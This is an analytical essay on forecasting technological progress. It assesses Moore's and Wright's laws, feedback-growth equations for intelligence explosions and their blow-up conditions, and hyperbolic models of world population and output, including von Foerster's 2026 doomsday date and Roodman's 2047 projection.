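Kurzweil thought it was obvious that the sixth method would be three-dimensional circuits. He mentioned carbon nanotubes, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing among the technologies "in the wings".

Chipmakers already stack memory cells in layers, but they have only begun to do the same with processors. Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics* describes how manufacturers cut the cost of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, by stacking 32 or more layers of cells. According to *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026), Huawei raised density by 55% in a single generation by folding its circuits into layers, from about 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. That was a big step for a company with limited access to the best manufacturing equipment, but it did not make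 Huawei's chips the densest. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* cites an estimate of 313 million for the densest cells in TSMC's conventional 2-nanometre process.

Carbon nanotubes were already working in laboratories in 2001. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) still lists them as a candidate to replace silicon, with economic and engineering barriers to mass production. Another candidate is sheets of material a few atoms thick. According to *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), processors made from them have about as many transistors as Intel's first commercial processor, from 1971.

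*the pace of progress 4 years later* acknowledges a similar mistake from 2021, when its author listed many possible replacements for existing memory. Little has been heard of most of them since. The author now thinks that having ten candidate solutions helps less than it seems to, and that novel nanotechnologies have a "really, really bad base rate". *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's *Technology Review* also made poor forecasts of which new technologies would become breakthroughs.

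Kurzweil could reply that he only needed to predict that a successor would appear, not which one. The history of electronics gives him some support, since Kressel, writing for the OECD, attributes its renewed bursts of progress to "unanticipated innovations". But a prediction that doesn't specify when the successor will appear, or by what measure, is very hard to refute, because even after ten flat years for DRAM a believer can still say that the next method is late.

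Even the number of past successions depends on where one technology is taken to end and the next to begin. Kurzweil treats integrated circuits as one method with one S-curve, while *Moores Law and Bigger Chips Again* (2021) describes the density of Intel's chips between 1959 and 2013 as two successive S-curves. To estimate how often successors arrive, someone would have to list technologies as they neared their limits, before knowing what came next. Kurzweil drew up his list of five methods afterwards, for a technology already famous for continuing to improve.

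### Are chips typical?

Smil complains mainly, in IEEE Spectrum, that rapid progress in chips has given people false expectations about everything else. American corn yields have risen by about 2% a year since 1950. Steam turbogenerators became about 1.5% more efficient each year during the twentieth century. The fuel economy of new American cars improved by 2.5% a year between 1973 and 2014, and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010. Doubling takes 35 years at 2% a year, long enough for transistor counts to double seventeen times at Moore's pace.

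Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, argue that information technologies are not special, because costs in many other industries, including beer brewing, have also fallen roughly exponentially. This is compatible with Smil's point about the rate of improvement, because an exponential decline can be slow. The rate matters more for a forecast of rapid, general transformation, since people need food, steel and transport as well as information technology.

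### How well trends predict costs

Nagy and colleagues collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering between 10 and 39 years. They then pretended to stand at various points in the past, fitted several formulas to the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Two formulas did best. A generalized version of Moore's law has cost falling by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has cost falling by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

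cost = *B* × (cumulative production)^−*w*

Wright's law performed slightly better than Moore's law. The two formulas rest on very different ideas about momentum. Under Moore's law, costs fall over time regardless of what anyone does, whereas under Wright's law they fall because people learn by continuing to make the product, so progress stops if production stops.

These ideas are hard to distinguish using the records, because production of almost every technology in the collection also grew exponentially. If costs fall at 10% a year while cumulative production grows at 30%, then *w* is one third, and both formulas give the same line. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when one formula makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction. A steady fall in cost is therefore no evidence that progress is inevitable, because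 it fits equally well with progress that depends on decades of rising investment.

Forecasts further into the future have larger errors. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

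Farmer and Lafond turned this into a general rule. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They modelled each one as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *y* is the logarithm of cost, *μ* is the average yearly change (the drift), and *n* is a random shock. Costs don't automatically recover from a bad year, because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost. The table shows the average change for some of the technologies they studied.

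| Technology | Years of data | Average change in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 0.8 years |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 1.4 years |
| DRAM | 37 | −36% | 1.5 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity (dropped from the tests) | 20 | +14% | none (doubled in 5 years) |

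A forecast made *τ* years ahead from *m* past yearly changes has an expected squared error proportional to *τ* + *τ*²/*m*. The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from misjudging the drift. With five past changes, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is about five times as large at ten years as at one year, and nine times as large at twenty. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula against more than 6,000 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years, which roughly doubles the squared error.

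This is the best evidence for persistence in the debate, because it comes with a tested margin of error. But the choice of data introduces a bias. The authors dropped nuclear power, crude oil and eleven others after looking at their full records, which a forecaster at the time could not have done, although they report that their basic results do not depend on which data they include. There are also signs that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond eleven years. Some of the curves starting to flatten would explain this, but few of the records are long enough to tell.

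Transistors show how badly a well-tested trend can fail. Given their long record and steady drift, the formula predicts a 150-fold fall in cost over ten years, with a 95% range from about 15-fold to 1,500-fold. Asterisk's figures show no fall at all between 2011 and 2021, so a forecast made in 2011 would have missed by more than four standard deviations. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but argue that breaks are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Their results support this across dozens of technologies and horizons of a few years. But their method assumes that the same process will continue. It measures how far costs usually stray from a trend, and contains no law that would keep any particular trend going.

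## When self-feeding growth produces a singularity

Farmer and Lafond's model takes the pace of improvement as given. Feedback models are meant to explain that pace by making it depend on how much progress has already happened. Most of them come down to one equation, in which a small change to one number determines whether growth slows down, stays exponential or becomes infinite in a finite time.

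### One equation, three outcomes

Let *A* stand for capability, such as the efficiency of an AI system, and let *t* be time in years. The equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*p*

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The constant *k* sets the starting pace, and the growth exponent *p* sets how strongly existing capability speeds up further growth. If *p* is 0, existing capability doesn't affect the speed, so growth is linear. If *p* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed, and if *p* is 2, doubling *A* quadruples it.

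Each doubling requires twice the gain of the one before, since going from 1 to 2 adds 1 and going from 2 to 4 adds 2. But growth is also 2^*p* times as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the last. The table shows the results for three values of *p*, with *A* starting at 1 and *k* set to 0.7 per year.

| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1.18 years | 0.99 years | 0.84 years |
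| Each later doubling, compared with the last | 1.41 times as long | the same | 0.71 times as long |
| *A* after 2 years | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
| *A* after 2.8 years | 3.9 | 7.1 | 2,500 |
| *A* after 10 years | 20 | 1,097 | no value |

When *p* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and the doubling times have a finite sum. In the last column they are 0.84, 0.59, 0.42, 0.30 years and so on, which add up to 2.86 years. The general date comes from adding up the time that *A* spends at each level on its way from 1 to some higher level *a*:

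time to reach *a* = (1 − *a*^(1 − *p*)) / (*k*(*p* − 1))

As *a* grows without limit, the power of *a* shrinks to zero, which leaves the blow-up date

*t*\* = 1 / (*k*(*p* − 1))

With *k* at 0.7 and *p* at 1.5, that is 1/0.35, or 2.86 years.

When *p* is 0.5, progress feeds on itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Examples of technology helping people build technology are easy to find, but they show only that *p* is above zero.

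The date is also very sensitive to *p* when *p* is close to 1. With the same *k*, the formula reaches infinity after about 7 years if *p* is 1.2, after 14 years if it is 1.1, after 143 years if it is 1.01, and never if it is 1. A measurement of *p* as 1.1, give or take 0.1, would therefore be consistent with a singularity in seven years or with none at all.

Even when the exponent *p* is known, the predicted date depends on how a forecaster interprets the doubling time. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give an example with *p* at 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If 4.5 months describes the growth rate at the start, the formula reaches infinity after 16.65 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, with growth speeding up along the way, the formula reaches infinity after 19 months.

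### Where the exponent comes from

Computer scientists were building such models long before economists applied theirs to AI. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that the rate of improvement would rise in proportion to the number of computer scientists, counting machines as well as people, and that a fixed yearly budget would buy more machines as they got cheaper. If each year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much capacity as the entire human computer science community, the model reached infinity in about four and a half years. With a hundredth of that budget, it still took only a little over 21 years. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he expected a growth factor of at least 100 rather than a literal infinity.

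In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) found singularities under a wide range of assumptions. He first supposed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, as when one engineer finds an algorithm that needs half the work and another finds a circuit that fits twice as many parts into the same space. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add it at a pace proportional to their speed, the result is a singularity. Moravec soon decided that the multiplying assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried several weaker assumptions, and the singularity disappeared only when speed rose in proportion to knowledge. To his surprise, it returned when speed rose with the square of knowledge.

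In a message quoted in the mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating so many computers and people would become harder. The post added that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth.

Recent models of AI research answer both complaints by starting from an economist's equation that already includes diminishing returns:

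d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *δ* is a constant and *L* is the number of researchers. The exponent *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, *p* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1, so progress cannot even stay exponential.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how automation changes this. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If they become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The exponents then combine into *p* = 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is above 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. Li and colleagues write this as *p* = 1 + *β*(*r* − 1), where *r* is *λ*/*β*, the returns to research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI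 R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, which would put *p* above 1 for as long as they held.

The key step is making *L* depend on *A*. A better microscope helps biologists without creating more of them, but an AI system that can do research adds to the research workforce. Improving the system therefore increases research labour, which human researchers supply slowly. Ord cautions against misreading the word "intelligence", since *A* in this model measures how cheaply an AI system does work that people can already do. A runaway process would first produce a huge amount of labour at that level, though the systems could put some of it into making themselves more intelligent.

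### Faster than exponential, with no end date

As long as the speed of growth is a power of *A*, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on some date. This is a peculiarity of powers. Another simple equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*

where the logarithm is the natural one. If *A* starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. The logarithm of *A* grows exponentially, so *A* itself grows as a double exponential, and it has a finite value at every date.

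The doubling times are 0.69 years, 0.41, 0.29, 0.22 and so on, shrinking roughly like the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. Their sum has no finite limit, so infinitely many doublings take forever. With *p* at 1.5, by contrast, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so the total is finite.

Ord gives a general test for growth whose speed is any positive function *f*(*A*). Growing by a small amount takes that amount divided by the speed, so the total time to reach infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) from the starting level upward. If this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, there is a mathematical singularity. A small change in *f* can determine whether the condition holds, as Moravec (2003) had found by trial and error in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. A speed of *x*(1 + log *x*) gives a double exponential without a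 singularity, but squaring the logarithmic factor produces one.

Kurzweil preferred the double exponential. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Those two assumptions give the standard equation with *p* equal to 1, an ordinary exponential. To match the shrinking doubling times in his data, he added the resources that people devote to computing and assumed that these also grow exponentially, which makes knowledge grow as a double exponential.

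Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, asked why these resources should grow on a fixed schedule, since the second feedback loop in Kurzweil's own law makes them depend on progress. If they grow as any positive power of knowledge, *p* rises above 1 and the model has a singularity. Sandberg thought any positive feedback would produce a singularity. This is slightly too strong, because resources that grew only with the logarithm of knowledge would give Kurzweil's double exponential instead.

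Kurzweil also reached the same result another way. He argued that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size, because doubling the number of people on the internet makes it more useful to him but not twice as useful. The total value of a network with *n* users is then proportional to *n* × log *n*, and he used a term of the same form for knowledge. He knew that a power above 1 would lead to a singularity but doubted this would happen, because he found it "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world with finite matter and energy.

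A finite world also rules out a double exponential that continues forever, so the objection doesn't show which formula fits better before growth slows. Sandberg puts the physical limit on the information in an object with a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre at around 10^43 bits. The double exponential that starts at 2 passes that number in just under five years. Kurzweil's other reason was that his data followed a double exponential, but his own chart of computing since 1939 no longer shows one.

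### Real loops take time

The equations above treat feedback as instantaneous, so any gain in capability immediately speeds up research. In practice, somebody has to train an improved AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord compares this with the feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to come back, and the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to matter, but a trip around the loop in AI research may take months or years. Ord calls the time one trip takes the generation time.

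Suppose that the generation time is fixed at three months. Only finitely many generations can pass by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite no matter how fast the gains grow. The equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*², starting from 1, reaches infinity after one year. If the gain of *A*² arrives once a year instead, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million, which is very fast growth but not a singularity.

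Li and colleagues prove a similar result for equations in which growth depends on capability at an earlier time. Any fixed delay prevents blow-up in their model, but growth is still double exponential if *r* is above 1. With *r* at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the total number of doublings so far would eventually rise by 39% every three months.

By Ord's theorem, growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold. First, the generation times, meaning how long each trip takes, must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wondered how a runner could complete infinitely many stages. Second, capability must grow without bound as the trips continue.

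Large gains cannot produce a singularity if the trips shorten too slowly. Ord imagines a loop whose trips take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, with each trip multiplying *A* by 2^*A*. It has no singularity, because those times have no finite sum. He then imagines a loop whose trips shorten slightly faster, with the *n*th taking 1/*n*^1.01 years, but whose gains shrink. The first trip adds 1 to *A*, the next 1/2, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This loop does have a singularity. But if *A* starts at 1 in both, the first loop reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years, while the second is still at about 70 after fifty years and takes a century to reach infinity. Whether growth has a mathematical singularity can have almost nothing to do with how dramatic it would be to live through.

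### Solomonoff's example with a speed limit

Ord uses a simplified version of Solomonoff's model to show the effect of generation time. In the model, computers double in speed every two years, and then AI systems running on them take over the research. After the first doubling, the artificial researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The doubling times, starting with the first two years, add up to four years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

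If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to produce a new chip, the first five doublings are complete after 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years. At year 4, when the singularity would have occurred without this limit, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. They double four more times over the next year, so by year 5 they are 512 times as fast. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, they would have been less than six times as fast.

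The three-month limit turns a singularity into a fast exponential only because each trip in this example brings one doubling. If the limit stayed at three months but successive trips brought factors of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, computers would be 1,024 times as fast after one year and about 69 billion times as fast after two. The doubling time would shrink toward zero, but there would still be no singularity. Ord therefore distinguishes doubling time from generation time. Growth is faster than exponential when its doubling time keeps shrinking, but it can become singular only if the generation time shrinks too.

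The length of training runs may limit how short the loops in AI research can become. Chan and colleagues report that these runs can currently take three months or more. They see possible ways around this, such as improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, but say it is unclear how far these can go. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* ranks the loops by delay, with software the shortest and chip production the longest, because companies have to build new factories. Ord gives a range from seconds, for rewriting the software around a finished model, to decades, for replacing today's machines for making chips. He thinks a loop that repeats every few seconds would soon run out of improvements if nothing else about the model changed.

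A minimum generation time also suggests when to stop trusting the smooth equation. With *p* at 1.5 and *k* at 0.7, capability has grown sixteenfold after 2.14 years, and the formula gives about two and a half months for the next doubling. If each generation takes three months to build, the formula now includes contributions from systems that aren't finished yet.

Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. At first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and finally it levels off as an S-curve. This sequence assumes that each generation improves capability by a constant factor, which Ord finds plausible but does not try to measure.

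The final level might be well short of perfect intelligence. Progress could stop because silicon chips or neural networks reach their limits, or because the training data leave out things that people know but have never written down. It could also stop earlier, if the systems became too complicated to keep improving.

### Infinities that do no harm

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time between failures. Suppose a machine fails on 10% of its tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point each month. At first it fails once every 10 tasks on average. After five months it fails once every 20 tasks, after eight once every 50, and after nine once every 100. After ten months it no longer fails, so the average time between failures is infinite. That average follows an exact hyperbola, even though reliability rises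 in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

In Ord's view, the length of task that an AI system can finish, which the evaluation organisation METR tracks, behaves somewhat like time between failures. An infinite length would mean that the system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. It might still be bad at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas, and another system could solve much harder problems.

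Whether an ability is growing exponentially, or faster, also depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the odds that a program will beat a given opponent have risen exponentially. A singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. The singularity disappears only on a scale with a maximum, such as percent correct.

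### What a finite record can settle

Growth can keep speeding up without producing a singularity. If some measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability follows a curve close to e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months. That curve is finite at every date.

More months of data would not settle whether growth will blow up, because that depends on how fast capability grows at every level from here to infinity, and a record covers only the levels already observed. Growth could follow *p* = 1.5 until capability had increased a millionfold and then become an ordinary exponential, or the reverse. Ord still counts measured returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. He would also want to know whether returns are rising or falling and how far the generation time can drop, so he suggests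 that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

Acceleration would be hard to detect early even if the standard equation were exactly right. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees each improvement as it happens, knows the starting rate of improvements, and has to decide whether that rate is constant or rising. With *p* at 1.39 and improvements of 5% each, their formula implies that the observer needs about 45 improvements to keep the chance of either kind of mistake at 5%. By then capability would have grown ninefold, and on average more than half the time to the singularity would have passed. Real observers would do worse, since they see papers and new models rather than a neat list of improvements.

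In the same model, the typical error in forecasting the date stays a constant fraction of the expected time remaining, even as the date approaches. If each improvement doubles capability, that fraction is about 37%, whether a decade or a week remains.

### Explosions without infinity

Some economists have treated a singularity in a growth model as, roughly, a mathematical mistake. Sandberg describes a model of knowledge in which they ruled out every *p* above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, and every *p* below 1 because knowledge would then have started from zero at a definite date in the past. That left only exponential growth. Sandberg objects that this reasoning requires the equation to hold for all time, which nobody should expect of such a simple model.

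An equation that predicts a singularity can be very accurate before it fails. The standard example with *p* at 1.5 reaches 1,000 times its starting level about a month before its singularity, and a million times about a day before. If some limit stopped growth at 1,000 times the starting level, the equation could have been right for the first 97% of the time leading up to the predicted date. World population similarly followed a hyperbola until about 1970.

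Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models expects capability to become infinite, and Sandberg found few people who thought infinite progress plausible in any field. Even so, definitions of an intelligence explosion differ on whether capability must become infinite. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which a fixed generation time makes impossible. Chan and colleagues define it as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, which a fixed generation time need not prevent.

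Under their definition, the case for an explosion depends on how much progress speeds up and how soon. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stayed at their estimated levels and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Either condition could easily fail, but a proof that capability stays finite is irrelevant to whether they hold.

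Even a constant speed-up would be serious. Ord supposes that AI makes research ten times as fast and that this factor never rises. The curve of progress would have the same shape as with human researchers alone, but companies, regulators and safety researchers would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

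## What the long history of population and output shows

Few predictions of a singularity have had as long and clear a test as one made in 1960, when three members of an electrical engineering department calculated that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual S-curve for animal populations, such as fruit flies competing for food in a milk bottle. They thought that people might be different because they communicate. People form coalitions instead of competing with one another as animals that can't communicate do, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition may protect its members better and raise their standard of living, so each extra person would raise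 the growth rate.

To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them:

*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / *T*^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *T* is the number of years left until 2026.87, a date with a margin of error of 5.5 years. The formula typically differed from the data by about 7%. In the standard growth equation, *p* is about 2, so the growth rate rises in proportion to population, and each doubling takes about half of the remaining time.

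The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, which fell on a Friday in 2026. The authors meant the fit seriously but named the day as a joke, since the margin was more than five years either way, though TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* told readers that the calculation rested on "earnest and scholarly equations". They calculated that, with the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backward, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

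The table compares the formula with population counts, in billions. The counts up to 1990 come from the historical series in Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the last two are rounded United Nations figures.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% |
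| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2016 | 16.9 | 7.5 | 9.1% |

The formula still looked good in the 1990s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, population was above the formula's prediction. But the growth rate had already peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fallen, while the formula required it to keep rising. Population had grown faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s, which hid the change for about a quarter of a century. For New Year's Day 2026, the formula gave about 205 billion people.

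### Smaller families

Von Foerster and colleagues expected technology to keep up with population for at least three more generations, as it had for a hundred. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They wanted society to control fertility with a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the average family to a little above two children and cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on larger families.

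Something close to that halving has since happened. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites UN figures showing that average births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Some governments, most notably China's, used coercion, but fertility also fell in countries that left the decision to families. Demographers call the shift from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition.

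The forecast therefore failed because people changed their behaviour while food supplies were growing. Growth in the milk bottle ended in a different way, and measurements of the planet's resources would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer, an economist, gave the equation a firmer foundation by describing a loop between people and ideas. Discovering an idea takes the same effort however many people use it, and one person can use it without leaving less for others. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can benefit from all of them. In Kremer's simplest model, the growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population.

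Ideas also lead to more people. Kremer followed the English economist Thomas Malthus in assuming that, for most of history, population grew whenever income rose above a basic level, until crowding on the available land brought income back down. With technology *A*, population *N* and a land share of one third, which Kremer considered generous, income per person is

*A* / *N*^(1/3)

For income to stay the same, *N* must grow as the cube of *A*. A 1% improvement in technology therefore supports about 3% more people. Since technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to population, population's percentage growth rate must also be proportional to population, as in the doomsday equation.

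Kremer's figures go back a million years. Population grew by about 0.0045% a year after 10,000 BC, 0.056% after AD 1, 0.45% after 1750 and 2% in the 1960s. Across the whole record, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year.

This correlation could also arise if technology sped up for some other reason and population followed. Kremer therefore compared societies that had no contact and so could not share ideas. Those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. The economists Ashraf and Galor tested the other half of the loop and found that, between AD 1 and 1500, better technology and more productive land raised population density but had no significant effect on living standards. Both results support the mechanism without relying on the shape of the world curve.

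The model also explains how the loop could break. Technology improves faster as population grows, but people can multiply only so fast. Once technology outpaces births, income per person starts to rise. Kremer assumed, from evidence on modern families, that people with higher incomes eventually have fewer children, partly because their time becomes more valuable. Population growth then slows, so the rising incomes that the loop produced end it. This explains the demographic transition well, but Kremer was writing 25 years after population growth peaked and chose his assumptions knowing what they had to explain.

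Some feedback remained after the transition, because richer societies could still spend more on research and larger populations still had more potential inventors. But more output no longer automatically led to more people.

### An explosion in 2047

World output might reflect a society's capacity to innovate better than population does, and output has kept growing quickly since the 1960s. Roodman therefore modelled output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and explained the results for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His series starts at $1.6 billion a year (4 million people living on $400 each) and ends at $73.6 trillion, both in 1990 dollars.

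In his equation, the growth rate of output depends on the level of output, with an adjustment for depreciation and a random shock at every moment. A plague or an early invention therefore affects everything that comes later. In the best fit, the growth rate rises as the 0.55 power of output, so *p* is 1.55 and each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before.

Roodman simulated thousands of alternative histories with this equation. In a sample of twenty that began in 10,000 BC, output became infinite by 3000 BC in one, but had not by AD 5000 in others. In simulations that started from actual output in 2019, the median year for output to become infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output would never explode was about 1 in 10^69. Roodman points out that this probability does not account for the possibility that the equation itself is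 wrong.

His model is closer to ordinary economics than it may seem. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills produce twice the output, and better technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. If investment grows in proportion to output, each stock grows by 4 units in the next generation, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. A generation later, the stocks reach 42 and output reaches 1,764.

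If every input depends on output, output usually explodes or collapses. The economist Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates for reasons outside the model. Roodman argues that economists have therefore mostly assumed steady growth rather than explained it. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, his simulated explosion turned into a crash.

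The example is weakest in its assumption that extra output produces extra workers, a link that the demographic transition broke. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that models of this kind, combined with the transition, can explain both ten thousand years of acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in leading economies over the last 150 years. If so, Roodman's equation describes a feedback loop that no longer exists in that form.

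His own tests support the same conclusion. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to some year and checked where the next observation fell among the simulated paths. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four observations since 1990 were low. If the model were correct, its errors would have been scattered more evenly.

The slowdown pushes the projected date back considerably. On a smooth curve with Roodman's exponent that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have been growing by 6.5% a year in 2019. In his data, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of about 3.7% a year. With the same exponent and that starting rate, the curve would reach infinity in the late 2060s, and only if growth began accelerating again at once.

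Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its steady recent growth suggests, and that another great acceleration is possible, most plausibly through AI, though he doesn't expect infinite output. He also quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard a singularity in such a model as a warning of an abrupt change of regime. Population went through such a change, but it was a slowdown and came more than half a century before the predicted date.

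### A few eras in place of one curve

The economist Robin Hanson saw a sequence of separate eras in the same kind of data. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted world output over two million years with three exponentials. In a revised version from 2000, output doubles every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years under industry, with a long transition before the industrial rate fully takes over. In this model, growth is steady within each era and accelerates when a faster-growing way of living displaces a slower one.

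Hanson's curve had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers, so it should fit more closely. He also used the data up to 1900 to forecast how much output would grow over the twentieth century. The version he preferred forecast 22-fold growth, while a related version that adds four exponentials together forecast 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold.

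Hanson concluded that a history of steady growth eras implies a more turbulent future than a hyperbola does. If the next era speeds up growth as much as past ones did, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. He based this range on three past accelerations, one of which compares the spread of human hunters with the growth of animal brains, which is not economic growth. The timing is even less certain. If eras end after similar amounts of total growth, the next one should already have begun, in 1976 or 1996. A different assumption gives 2067, 2075 or 2120.

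His preferred model, like Roodman's, predicted faster growth than the world has had. In it, industry overtakes the older mode in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year by then, well above the 3.7% in Roodman's data for the preceding two decades.

### How much of the record is guesswork

World population figures for 5000 BC are estimates, since nobody took a census. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC and concluded that they ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also examined newer archaeological evidence, such as counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, and found little sign of smooth hyperbolic growth.

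Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up greatly around the Industrial Revolution, but he doubts that this continued an older trend. He thinks a one-time jump fits the evidence at least as well. When he fitted a growth equation to population data from before 1700, the result was compatible with a constant growth rate. He also thinks Kremer gave too much credit to innovation. Premodern farmers produced more partly because they cleared land, acquired draft animals and adopted crops from elsewhere.

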